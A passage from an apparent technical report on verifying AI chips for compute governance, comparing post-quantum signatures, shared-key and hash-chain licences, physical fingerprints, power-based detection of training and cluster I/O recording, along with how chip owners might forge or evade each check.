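3. The regulator signs the top value once and sends each block its licence, the inclusion proof and the signature.
4. The block works its way up from its own nonce to the top value, then checks the signature on it.

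Two billion is slightly less than 2<sup>31</sup>, so the inclusion proof has 31 hashes and takes 992 bytes. With Petrie's larger total, the proof would have 35 hashes. Checking the signature takes another 530 hashes with LMS or 2,100 with SLH-DSA-128s. The regulator could build the whole tree in about ten minutes on one processor core.

At one signature a day, the regulator would make only 1,825 signatures over five years. An LMS tree of height 10 would run out after 1,024 days, but one of height 15 would last almost 90 years. Engineers at Verisign are developing a similar technique for the internet's address directory. *Stateless Hash-Based Signatures in Merkle Tree Ladder Mode (SLH-DSA-MTL) for DNSSEC* (Fregly, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use one SLH-DSA signature to authenticate a growing series of records.

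Daily batches would inconvenience honest owners, because Petrie's blocks lose their allowance whenever the chip loses power. A chip that restarted just after the day's signature would sit idle until the next one. Hourly batches would shorten the wait and still need only 43,800 signatures in five years, with 27 hashes in each inclusion proof.

Batching would also mean that each regulator in a group signs a single value covering two billion licences, so a dishonest official who built the tree could slip in licences for smuggled chips. To catch this, the others would have to rebuild the tree from the full list and compare that list with their own records before signing.

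### Which scheme to use where

The choice depends on how often a key signs, who controls the signer's memory, and whether anyone can replace the public key later. LMS and XMSS suit a signer that signs rarely and in a controlled place. SLH-DSA is safer if the signer might lose track of which one-time keys it has used, as long as the signer can take a fraction of a second for each signature. ML-DSA is best for frequent or urgent signatures when the public key can be replaced.

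| Use | Suitable scheme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | LMS | The manufacturer signs rarely and keeps the count, and the chip can check quickly at start-up |
| Licences | SLH-DSA, on the top value of each batch | The regulator can keep backups, and the key may be in mask ROM for the chip's life |
| Attestation reports and location replies | ML-DSA | The chip signs often and its owner could interfere with a count |
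| Log heads | SLH-DSA | Log servers are often restored from backups, and a few kilobytes per head is little |

D'Onghia and Lioy also favour hash-based signatures for firmware, because the manufacturer, not the device, has to keep count. For attestation, they cite tests in which FN-DSA, another lattice scheme, outperformed ML-DSA. FN-DSA signatures are only 666 to 1,280 bytes, but the scheme needs precise floating-point arithmetic that small security processors may lack. In May 2026, Ericsson still described FN-DSA as a future standard.

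A chip could sign its reports with a fast ML-DSA attestation key and use a more conservative SLH-DSA identity key only to certify that attestation key. It would need a new certificate only after a firmware update, so the slowness of SLH-DSA signing would hardly matter. If someone later broke ML-DSA, the manufacturer could send new firmware, signed with LMS, that contained a different algorithm. The chip would then certify a new attestation key with its old identity key, and no inspector would have to visit it.

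## Replacing signatures with shared secrets and physical fingerprints

A regulator can recognise a chip without a public-key signature, by sharing a secret with it or by measuring physical traits that no other chip has. Neither a quantum computer nor a new attack on elliptic curves would defeat these methods. But the regulator usually has to store something that it, or a thief, could use to impersonate the chip.

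### One secret key per chip

Authentication with a symmetric key starts at the factory.

1. The manufacturer generates a random 256-bit key *k* for each chip, burns it into the chip's fuses, and gives the regulator a copy along with the chip's serial number.
2. When the regulator wants a report, it sends the chip a nonce.
3. The chip computes a tag from *k*, the nonce and the report, using HMAC, and sends the tag with the report.
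4. The regulator looks up *k* and checks the tag.

An owner without the key could not feasibly guess it, even with a quantum computer. The tag is only 32 bytes, and a chip can compute it in microseconds, so the method would suit location checks. The keys for a million chips would fill 32 megabytes. Factory enrolment is already routine for some products. The US chipmaker Microchip programs a unique factory key into every device in four of its product families, according to its *Secure Initial Key Loading* (2025).

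Unlike usage reports, these keys have to stay secret on their way to the regulator, so the manufacturer should deliver them by hand or use post-quantum encryption. Otherwise, an eavesdropper who recorded the transfer could impersonate every chip on the list if public-key cryptography later broke.

### Why a tag proves nothing to a rival

Anyone with the shared key needed to check a tag can also make one, so a tagged report is poor evidence in a dispute. If country A accuses country B of running a chip for 6,000 hours, far over an agreed limit, B can reply that A forged the report. A court given the key could confirm that the tag was correct, but not who made it. A domestic regulator might be able to rely on such records if its courts trusted its staff and procedures.

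The regulator's database is also a single target for thieves. *T/Key* (Kogan, Manohar and Boneh, 2017) describes the same weakness in the one-time codes people use to log in to websites. The server has to store each user's secret key in a readable form, so one break-in can expose them all. The paper cites the attack on SecurID, a login token from the company RSA that used shared secrets, not RSA signatures. That attack led to further attacks on companies that relied on the tokens. A stolen database of chip keys would be at least as damaging, because the manufacturer may have no way to change keys stored in fuses.

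### Separate keys, split databases and sealed checkers

Giving each verifier a different key limits what any one of them can forge. The chip can derive these keys from a single secret *s*, for example as HMAC(*s*, "country A"), so it needs no extra storage. A thief who stole country A's database could then forge reports only to country A. The manufacturer should delete *s* after enrolment, or it could forge reports to every verifier.

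Separate keys can turn a report into evidence if the chip attaches a tag for every verifier. When A accuses B, a third country, C, can check its own tag on the report, which A could not have forged. C has to check promptly, because B controls the cable and could corrupt C's tag while leaving A's intact. A's evidence would then fail when A tried to use it. A country that joined later would have no tag to check. With 76 verifiers, the tags would also take more space than the smallest ML-DSA signature.

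Splitting the database makes the keys harder to steal. If a key is 1011, one agency can store 0110 and another 1101. Each string looks random on its own, and the key has a 1 wherever the two differ. The simplest way to check a tag is to combine the strings, but whoever does that can copy the key. It is safer to give the chip two complete keys, one shared with each agency, and have it make a tag with each. The regulator accepts a report only if both agencies approve it, so a thief needs both keys to forge one, and neither agency can forge one alone.

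A third approach is to lock the keys inside a tamper-resistant module that can check tags but never makes them. Its holder could then verify reports without being able to forge them, as with a public key. However, a rival state could keep the module in a laboratory for years, and a single extraction might reveal every key inside. The EUCLEAK flaw, for example, exposed the YubiHSM 2 to key extraction. A module on neutral ground, guarded by both sides, would be harder to attack.

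Researchers are also looking for ways to avoid a database. All About Industries' *A Shared Digital Fingerprint for Enhanced Chip Security Right from Manufacturing* describes an early attempt to create shared keys in the factory from a physical fingerprint that two chips have in common. An AI chip could have one copy of the fingerprint, and the chip that checks it could have the other. But a regulator checking a million AI chips would need a million partner chips.

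### Off-switches that share a secret with the regulator

Shared keys suit licences better than reports, because the regulator seldom has to prove to outsiders that it issued a licence, and only the chip needs to check it. The main risk is that the owner will read the key out of the chip. Petrie's main design for embedded off-switches avoids this risk by using ECDSA, so the chip holds no secret. But Petrie also proposes two kinds of security block that don't use public-key cryptography, and a manufacturer could mix these with the ECDSA blocks.

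The first kind uses the cipher AES-256. The factory writes a 256-bit key into each block's antifuses, which are links that start open and close permanently when programmed. The block generates a nonce, and the regulator computes a reply using AES and the key. The block accepts the licence if its own calculation gives the same result.

Petrie recommends a different secret for each block, so that reading one secret doesn't unlock other blocks. With 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, the regulator would have to store a billion keys, or 32 gigabytes. Ansari points out that Petrie's blocks are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. This matters more when every block holds a secret. Still, an attacker would have to extract hundreds of keys to unlock one chip and then start again on the next. Someone who copied the regulator's database could unlock every chip.

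The second kind uses no cipher. The factory gives each block 10,000 random secret bits and the regulator keeps a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. The bits are random, so no mathematical discovery could help a forger work out the ones the regulator has not yet revealed.

Each licence reveals up to 50 bits to the owner, who can save them. Petrie therefore suggests monthly licences and allows for about 100 over five years, including some issued after restarts. At worst, these would reveal 5,000 bits, or half the secret. A forger would then know about 25 of the 50 bits selected by a nonce and need up to 2<sup>25</sup> attempts to guess the rest. If the block accepted one attempt a second, trying them all would take 388 days.

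That estimate assumes that the forger keeps guessing against the same nonce. If the block issued a new nonce after each failure, some nonces would select mostly known bits. The forger would have a 3/4 chance of getting each position right, so an attempt would succeed with probability (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million, and the average wait would be only 20 days. But 5,000 bits is the worst case. Random nonces sometimes select the same position twice, so 100 licences would typically reveal about 3,900. The table allows for both effects.

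| Licences issued | Secret bits revealed | Average time to forge one licence, at one attempt a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (one a month for five years) | about 2,600 | about 350 years |
| 100 (Petrie's estimate) | about 3,900 | about 2.2 years |
| 150 | about 5,300 | 8 days |
| 200 | about 6,300 | 7 hours |

The design is therefore safe only if the regulator limits the number of licences. A block loses its allowance when the power goes off, so an owner could keep restarting the chip and asking for replacement licences. The regulator would have to stop issuing them after a certain number, even though some honest owners have unreliable power. A forged licence would unlock one block for only a month, but the forger could attack all the blocks on a chip at the same time.

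### Licences from a hash chain

A chip can also check licences using only a hash function, without holding any secret. The idea comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, whose *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (1981) describes a way for people to log in safely to a distant computer even if an intruder can read its files and listen to the line. The scheme could work as follows for an AI chip with weekly licences over five years.

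1. The regulator picks a random secret *x* for the chip and hashes it 260 times. The factory burns the result, *H*<sup>260</sup>(*x*), into the chip.
2. In the first week, the regulator sends *H*<sup>259</sup>(*x*) as the licence. The chip hashes it once, checks that the result matches the stored value, and burns one antifuse to record that it has used a licence.
3. In the second week, the regulator sends *H*<sup>258</sup>(*x*), which the chip hashes twice.
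4. This continues until the regulator releases *x* itself in the last week.

An owner who has this week's licence can calculate all the earlier ones by hashing forwards, but would have to reverse the hash to get next week's. Opening the chip wouldn't help, because it contains only the end of the chain. Each licence is 32 bytes, compared with 2,828 for an LMS signature from a height-20 tree. The antifuse counter would also be small. Petrie suggests a similar counter for blocks without a random number generator and calculates that 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years.

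The stored value has to reach the chip safely, since anyone who could replace it could start their own chain. Lamport suggested that users might copy their end value and carry it to the computer centre. The chain eventually runs out, and the chip then needs another end value. A factory could burn in several at the start, using 256 antifuses for each.

Each chip needs its own chain. If two chips shared one, an honest owner's licence would also unlock a smuggler's chip. Lamport likewise told users to pick a different *x* for each computer system. The regulator therefore has to guard either a secret for every chip or one master secret from which it derives them all. A thief who copied the full set or the master secret could license every chip in the scheme.

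A licence of this kind also carries no message, so it can permit one more week's worth of computation but can't specify a different amount or an approved model. It isn't tied to a nonce either, so it stays valid until the chip uses it. An owner could leave a chip idle in an approved data centre for a year, collect 52 licences, and then ship the chip abroad and run it for a year.

Kogan and colleagues describe the same problem in S/Key, a login system based on Lamport's scheme. S/Key also had a weakness called the "small n" attack, in which an attacker posing as the server asked the user for a password from further along the sequence. A chip's owner could try something similar by telling the regulator that the chip had reached week 200. If the regulator believed this and sent that week's licence, the owner could calculate the licences for all 199 earlier weeks. The regulator should therefore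 count the weeks itself.

Kogan and colleagues' T/Key system ties each value to a 30-second period so that old values expire. A chain of two million values lasts almost two years, and a phone can create it in under 15 seconds. This works for logins because the server has a reliable clock. An AI chip would need a clock that its owner could not stop or set back. T/Key also uses a slightly different hash at each step, because repeating the same one makes a chain of *k* steps about *k* times easier to reverse. A licence chain of 260 steps would lose only 8 of its 256 bits of security by repeating the same hash, so it would be safe either way.

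Chips could also identify themselves with a hash chain, which is made by hashing a secret *x* repeatedly. The chip would keep *x* and release the hashes one at a time, starting from the end of the chain. The regulator would store only the end value, which a thief couldn't use to impersonate the chip. But an owner who intercepted a released value could attach a false usage report to it, so a hash chain can show that a chip still exists but not how it has been used.

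### Keys from manufacturing variations

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can control or copy exactly. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes "weak" PUFs, which respond to one or a few fixed challenges and serve as a source of keys, from "strong" PUFs, which respond to a huge number of different challenges.

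The most common weak PUF uses SRAM, a type of memory found in most processors. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight differences between the transistors in each cell make most cells settle the same way every time. The chip turns this pattern into a key at start-up, so it stores no key that an attacker could read while the power is off.

Some cells give different values on later readings, and the chip has to correct these errors exactly, because a key with one wrong bit is useless. Suppose five cells read 01101 at the factory and should represent the key bit 1. The manufacturer stores the correction 10010, which marks the cells to flip to get 11111. If the cells later read 01001, applying the correction gives 11011, and the majority is still 1.

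Errors increase as the chip ages. Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs*, tested memories with 14-nanometre transistors. At the start of the test, 4–6% of the cells differed from the original reading. After 18 weeks at 75°C, which they equate to about half a year of normal use, under 13% did. With five cells per key bit, an error rate of 13% would corrupt a 256-bit key at almost every start-up. With 31 cells per bit, the key would fail about once in 14,000 start-ups and still need less than a kilobyte of memory.

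It is uncertain whether such a key would last for the life of an AI chip. Masoumian and colleagues extend their measurements in a straight line and get an increase of at least 36 percentage points over three years, which would make the pattern nearly useless. But in their simulation, which covers about three years, only 17.5% of cells need correction. Storing the opposite of the start-up pattern while the chip is running cuts this to 4.5%, because ageing then strengthens each cell's bias toward its usual start-up value. Older technology seems to age more slowly. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* reports a two-year test of 16 small circuit boards in which the number of flipped bits rose 19.3% from its starting level.

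A PUF can stop an attacker from reading a key out of a chip, but not from calculating it. For example, Microchip's *Supply Chain Assurance Certificate* explains that each PolarFire chip protects its private identity key with encryption that depends on an SRAM PUF. But that key is for the elliptic curve P-384, according to Microchip's *Factory ECC Key*, and the chip's certificate contains the matching public key. An attacker with a large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the certificate without touching the PUF. A buyer told that a chip has a "PUF-based identity" therefore needs to know which algorithm uses the key. If the PUF produced a symmetric key or the starting secret for an ML-DSA key, the identity would survive this attack.

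### Fingerprints that answer many challenges

A strong PUF could in theory replace the key altogether. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would send thousands of random challenges to the chip's PUF and record the responses. The regulator would later send one of these challenges, check the response against the record, and never use that challenge again.

The best-known design is the arbiter PUF. Two electrical signals race along a path of many stages, and each bit of the challenge determines whether they cross over at one stage. The response is 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. A path with 64 stages has 2<sup>64</sup> possible challenges, too many to record.

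But an attacker doesn't need to record them all. The difference between the arrival times is a sum of small delays, about one per stage, whose signs depend on the challenge. About 65 numbers therefore describe the whole circuit, and a simple machine-learning program can estimate them from examples. On simulated 64-stage PUFs, Rührmair and colleagues predicted 99% of the responses after training on 2,555 examples for 0.13 seconds. A chip's owner could collect that many examples in a few milliseconds. A temperature change of 45°C alters about 4.6% of the real circuit's responses, so a regulator who tolerated that many errors would also accept an imitation that gets 1% wrong.

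In 2007, designers responded with the XOR arbiter PUF, which combines several arbiter PUFs so that an attacker sees only whether an odd or even number of them answered 1. In 2015 a researcher broke it by repeating each challenge and noting which responses were unstable, which revealed the close races in the individual circuits. Making the circuits more reliable is not enough to prevent this kind of attack. Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack*, showed that an attacker can get the same information even from a perfectly reliable PUF by sending slightly different challenges and seeing how often the response changes.

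Researchers have broken other designs too. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists one from 2018 that was broken in 2020 and another from 2020 that was broken in 2024. Designers had usually tested their PUFs only against known attacks, so a better learning method could break a PUF that had passed. Fei and colleagues propose a way to calculate how well any attacker could predict new responses from a given set of old ones. Until such limits are well established, a strong PUF is a poor basis for governing AI chips, because progress in AI could make it easier to imitate.

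Hashing the responses inside the chip would hide them from the learning program, but the chip would first have to correct all the errors in them. Rührmair and colleagues warn that an attacker who can probe the signals before the hash can still build a model, and a chip's owner has plenty of time to try. Even if nobody could model the PUF, the regulator would still have to keep a secret list of challenges and responses. Anyone who stole the list could answer in the chip's place, so a strong PUF has the same database problem as a symmetric key.

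### Recognising a GPU by a race inside it

Existing GPUs may already differ enough for software to tell them apart. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could distinguish otherwise identical GPUs by small differences in the speed of their execution units. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) presented another browser-based method. Both papers treated fingerprinting as a threat to privacy, but a regulator could use the same effect to recognise a chip.

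Tee and Happel (2026) adapted Hohentanner and colleagues' method for Nvidia's H200 in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They were concerned that a smuggler might physically extract a GPU's identity key, but a fingerprint would be just as useful if the smuggler could calculate the key. Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter, and each unit records the number it reads. The order in which the units reach the counter varies between GPUs. The regulator supplies a random seed that determines which threads compete and how long each waits. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so an owner cannot replay an old one.

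Tee and Happel rented 24 GPUs and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as references and matched each remaining run to the closest reference. This identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

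These results show that the differences are measurable, but the test was much easier than a regulator's task. The program picked one GPU out of 24, while a regulator might have to pick one out of a million. The program also always chose the closest match, whereas a regulator would have to reject an impostor that wasn't on the list. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing or changes in temperature. They also leave open whether an owner could simulate a GPU's fingerprint or produce it faster than expected. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so in a location check, finishing even 1% sooner would let a chip be about 2,900 km farther away than it seemed.

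Enrolment would also take about 100 minutes per GPU if a regulator wanted a fresh seed every week for five years, since that would require 260 seeds with eight reference runs each. The list of seeds and reference results would have to stay secret, because a smuggler who had it could answer the regulator without the GPU.

Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the hardware. The regulator has to choose the seeds during enrolment, so the GPU can't tie its fingerprint to a later report. An owner could therefore send a genuine fingerprint with a false count of hours. Fingerprints could still help a regulator re-enrol chips after a break. The method needs only software, so a regulator could record fingerprints from GPUs already in data centres while their P-384 signatures still identify each chip. If those signatures later failed, the regulator could use the saved fingerprints to recognise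 the GPUs and give each one a new key.

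## Mechanisms that use no cryptography

If a regulator could no longer trust any message from a chip, it could still visit the data centre, read its electricity meter, and ask the manufacturer where the chips went. Many of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari rated for readiness are checks like these. Ansari groups the mechanisms by purpose, but they can also be sorted by the cryptography each needs to stop a dishonest owner.

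| What the mechanism needs | Count | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| A public-key signature | 8 | On-chip metering, location tracking, workload attestation, flexHEG claims, remote attestation with licences, joint control of training runs, off-switches, remote disablement |
| Only hashes or shared secrets | 1 | Proof of training by rerunning segments |
| No cryptography | 11 | Cloud records, workload classification, identity checks on cloud customers, power monitoring, chip registries and trade data, physical inspection, cloud access control, limits on links between chips, export controls, reporting and licensing of large training runs, controls on chipmaking equipment |

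The count is based on each mechanism's main published design. Off-switches, for example, would move to the middle row if a manufacturer built them from Petrie's AES or cipher-free blocks.

Five of the 11 in the last row are doubtful:

- **Chip registries.** A list of serial numbers needs no cryptography, but matching an entry to a distant chip usually requires the chip's signature.
- **Cloud records.** The provider writes these itself, and needs a signature only to show outsiders that nobody has changed them.
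- **Cloud access control.** A provider can simply turn off a customer's servers. But it recognises customers by their logins, which often rely on public-key cryptography.
- **Limits on links.** A slow cable needs no signature, whereas chips that exchange data quickly only with approved partners have to recognise those partners.
- **Licensing of training runs.** A legal duty to report needs no signature, but a licence that the chip enforces does.

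Moving all five to the first row would change the count to 13, one and six.

Ansari lists eight mechanisms as deployable today in at least one version, and all of them are in the last row. Another eight need signatures, and Ansari rates none of those better than near-term. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least mature. A break in public-key cryptography would therefore do more damage to plans for treaties than to most of the controls a regulator could use now.

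### Counting chips and tracing them from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure no one removed any. Governments could start this immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in.

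Inspectors can check a random sample of GPUs instead of opening every server. If an owner had declared 2,400 GPUs and removed 24 of them, checking 300 random positions would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one missing GPU. This assumes the inspector can tell a real GPU from a dummy put in its place. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for inspections of AI chips.

Baker and colleagues also propose checking the owner and location of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. This could catch the smuggler in Malaysia, who would have to account for any sampled chips already shipped to China. Chips already sold would be harder to trace. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who check a building's design during construction so that it can't contain hidden rooms.

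Factory records are a good starting point because few factories make advanced chips. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Customs data are less precise because they describe total trade and can't show where a particular chip went. Ansari cites research that uses them to identify countries through which chips reach forbidden buyers, but gives no error rate for this method. Both kinds of record will become less useful if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

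Satellites can photograph large data centres, and infrared images can show their heat. Baker and colleagues treat these images only as a supplement because a state could build underground or underwater. Baker and colleagues give no error rate. Small sites are also hard to spot. At 700 watts each, 2,400 H100s draw about 1.7 megawatts, and a building using that much power could probably pass for an ordinary factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

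### Detecting training from electricity use

When Ansari wrote in April 2026, no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since provided one. During training, a cluster's chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' requests produces no such rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

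Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would still mean about three false alarms a day at an honest data centre, so a regulator should judge a whole day at once. Of eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tested, only one defeated the program, by varying the amount of work in each training step so widely that the rhythm disappeared from up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model.

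These figures need testing on a real data centre. The simulated training run also accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, so the results don't show whether a meter could detect a modest run masked by a large chatbot service's power use. Other computing with a similar rhythm would set off false alarms. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead calculates an upper limit on the hidden computation that a power record allows. It leaves open how tightly such sensors can constrain a dishonest operator.

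Measuring each chip separately gives more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made all their recordings on a single Nvidia H200, using a current probe clamped around its power cables. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. A detector that had not seen the disguise it was tested on still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixes small model updates with ordinary inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule raised this to at least 98%.

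Power meters are better at putting an upper bound on how much an owner could have computed than at proving that chips are present. The smuggler could replace the 2,400 GPUs with electric heaters, which would produce the expected readings on both the meter and an infrared camera. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the heaters would cost about $1.5 million a year, which is small compared with the chips' $72 million value.

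### What the 95% accuracy figure measures

Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using data that cloud providers can collect, such as power and memory use. Ansari says this applies to cooperative settings. The source of the result, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), warns that it may not hold for the most advanced models in commercial use.

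The original experiment was narrower than Ansari's description suggests. The figure appears to come from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), which tested whether software could recognise which neural network was running on a computing cluster at MIT. According to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), researchers created the data by running ten known types of network and labelling the recordings by hand. All the recordings came from undisguised AI work. The 95% therefore doesn't measure how often the software would mistake a weather simulation for AI training, or how well it would detect someone trying to hide AI training.

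Gargiulo and Kulp cite a later test that did include cheating, in which a 2026 classifier using the GPU's own measurements caught only 42.6% of training under the most effective disguise. They also point out a more basic weakness: the owner's software reads those measurements, so it could replay an old recording of permitted work while the GPU did something else.

### Checking cloud customers and slowing the links

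Cloud providers can check the companies that rent their chips. A provider can ask who owns the customer and what the computing is for, then add up the customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. It doesn't have to look at the customer's code. A 2023 US executive order required identity checks on foreign customers, but another order revoked it in January 2025.

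Ansari cites no error rate for identity checks, and customers can defeat them with shell companies. A customer can also divide the work among several providers. In Ansari's example, a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, an open language model, into 58 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. Providers would notice only if they shared their records.

Slow links prevent training in another way, by stopping groups of chips from working together. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links between them but a very slow link to the outside. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, the group would need to send only about 1 megabyte a second to answer users. To train a model of 100 billion parameters with other groups, it would have to exchange updates of about 200 gigabytes, and each would take more than two days to send at that rate.

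Newer training methods exchange updates less often. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained at several sites that synchronised once every 38 minutes. In that time the slow link could carry 2.3 gigabytes, enough for a model with 1 billion parameters but not one with 100 billion, unless the developer compressed the updates heavily. Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would block frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

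### Signatures hidden in physical checks

Inspectors and meters often report electronically, which can make a physical check depend on public-key cryptography after all.

| Check | Where public-key cryptography may be hidden | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The inspector reads serial numbers through software that relies on signed firmware | Check marks on the hardware and take a few chips away for testing |
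| Camera | The camera signs its images before sending them | Collect the recordings in person |
| Power meter | The meter signs its readings | Give the meter a symmetric key shared with the regulator |
| Electronic seal | The seal signs a report that nobody has opened it | Use a seal that inspectors examine by eye |
| Link limit | Signed firmware sets the speed | Fit slower cables and block unused ports |
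| Whistleblower's message | Public-key encryption hides who sent it | Meet in person |

For whistleblowers, the risk is exposure rather than forgery. An employer who had recorded an employee's encrypted message could decrypt it years later and identify the sender. Regular meetings between employees and inspectors, which Baker and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would avoid this risk.

Cameras and meters are easier to repair than AI chips because the regulator can own them and replace them without interrupting anyone's computing. If they authenticate their readings with a shared key, whoever checks the readings could also forge them. Rival governments could avoid this problem by each clamping their own meter to the same cable.

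### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

Treaty designs increasingly put verification equipment outside the AI chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states might build and deploy such equipment after as little as several months of focused work, while new chip features would take several years to spread.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal. It describes a device that would sit on the cables between a cluster and the outside world.

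1. Inspectors make sure that the cluster has no other connection to the outside.
2. The device removes places where the developer could hide a message. It overwrites unused fields in each packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information.
3. The device hashes the contents with SHA-256 and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The developer keeps the original data.
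4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hashes and reruns the work without showing the data to the inspectors.

Some of the overwritten fields need random values that neither side can predict or control, so each side commits to a number, and then both reveal and combine their numbers. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, give each side a copy of the traffic it needs to check the other's equipment, so the two sides don't have to agree on a processor that both trust.

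Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce at most 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The inspectors would need up to 200 petabytes for the hashes, or far less if each hash covered more data. Covering more data per hash would also protect users' privacy, because an inspector could identify a token hashed on its own by trying all 200,000 or so possibilities.

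The hashes and commitments would survive both a quantum computer and a new attack on elliptic curves. The hashes don't need signatures, because they reach the inspectors over a dedicated fibre. But public-key cryptography still protects customers' traffic on its way to the data centre. The design also cites signed time-stamps as an established technology, though both sides could instead record when each hash arrives. To convince a third country later, they would have to exchange or publish summaries of their records, as with any other log.

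The device has larger weaknesses that don't involve signatures. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences in the results, as they do when they rerun parts of a training run, and a developer could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely prevent this. The device also can't stop a secret training run inside the cluster, only make it harder to get the results out. Nobody has built the device yet, and a developer might still be able to send data by radio or through the power lines.

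### Combining independent layers

Baker and colleagues' six layers are meant to back each other up. Only the layer built into the AI chips needs those chips to sign data. The network taps and power sensors are separate from the chips, and the other three layers rely on people.

The layers provide this backup only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose the chips, the taps and the sensors each miss a violation 20% of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. But if all three signed their reports with P-256, someone who could break P-256 keys could forge reports from all of them. Designers should therefore avoid using the same signature algorithm in every layer.

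The technical layers outside the chip rely partly on accounting. The developer declares what each chip did, inspectors check a sample, and the developer then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The same percentage of unexplained work matters more in larger clusters. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 5% of a year's work on 2,400 chips is about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. On 100,000 chips, 5% is enough for six runs at the threshold. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of that cluster's work to rule out even one such run, and Baker and colleagues doubt that outside sensors can be very precise.

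Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal some of what the sensors miss, because large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. However, a state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and such teams will become more practical as AI systems do more of the research. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable these methods are.

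### Cost and intrusion

Adding equipment outside the chip is much less expensive than replacing insecure chips, because it can be done in existing data centres. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Precise monitoring might still require millions of sensors, one for each chip. Tapping the links between individual chips would be even harder, because the data from one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive within seconds. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this by recording only the cluster's outside connections.

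Chip owners' main objection, a reasonable one, is that inspectors and their devices could steal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, as well as users' text. A slow meter on the whole building should reveal much less than a fast probe on each GPU, so regulators should start with the slow meter. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the devices' designs, limit how much data can leave the site, and have the owner's staff accompany inspectors, as states already do in nuclear inspections. They would also exempt anyone who doesn't use thousands of chips.

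States object that inspections threaten their sovereignty and could expose military work. *Verification for International AI Governance* advises them to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so they can admit inspectors later without revealing anything else. Ansari adds that governments could misuse chip registries and customer records to watch or punish their own citizens. Limiting the records to large users would reduce that risk but wouldn't protect a large company that had displeased its government.

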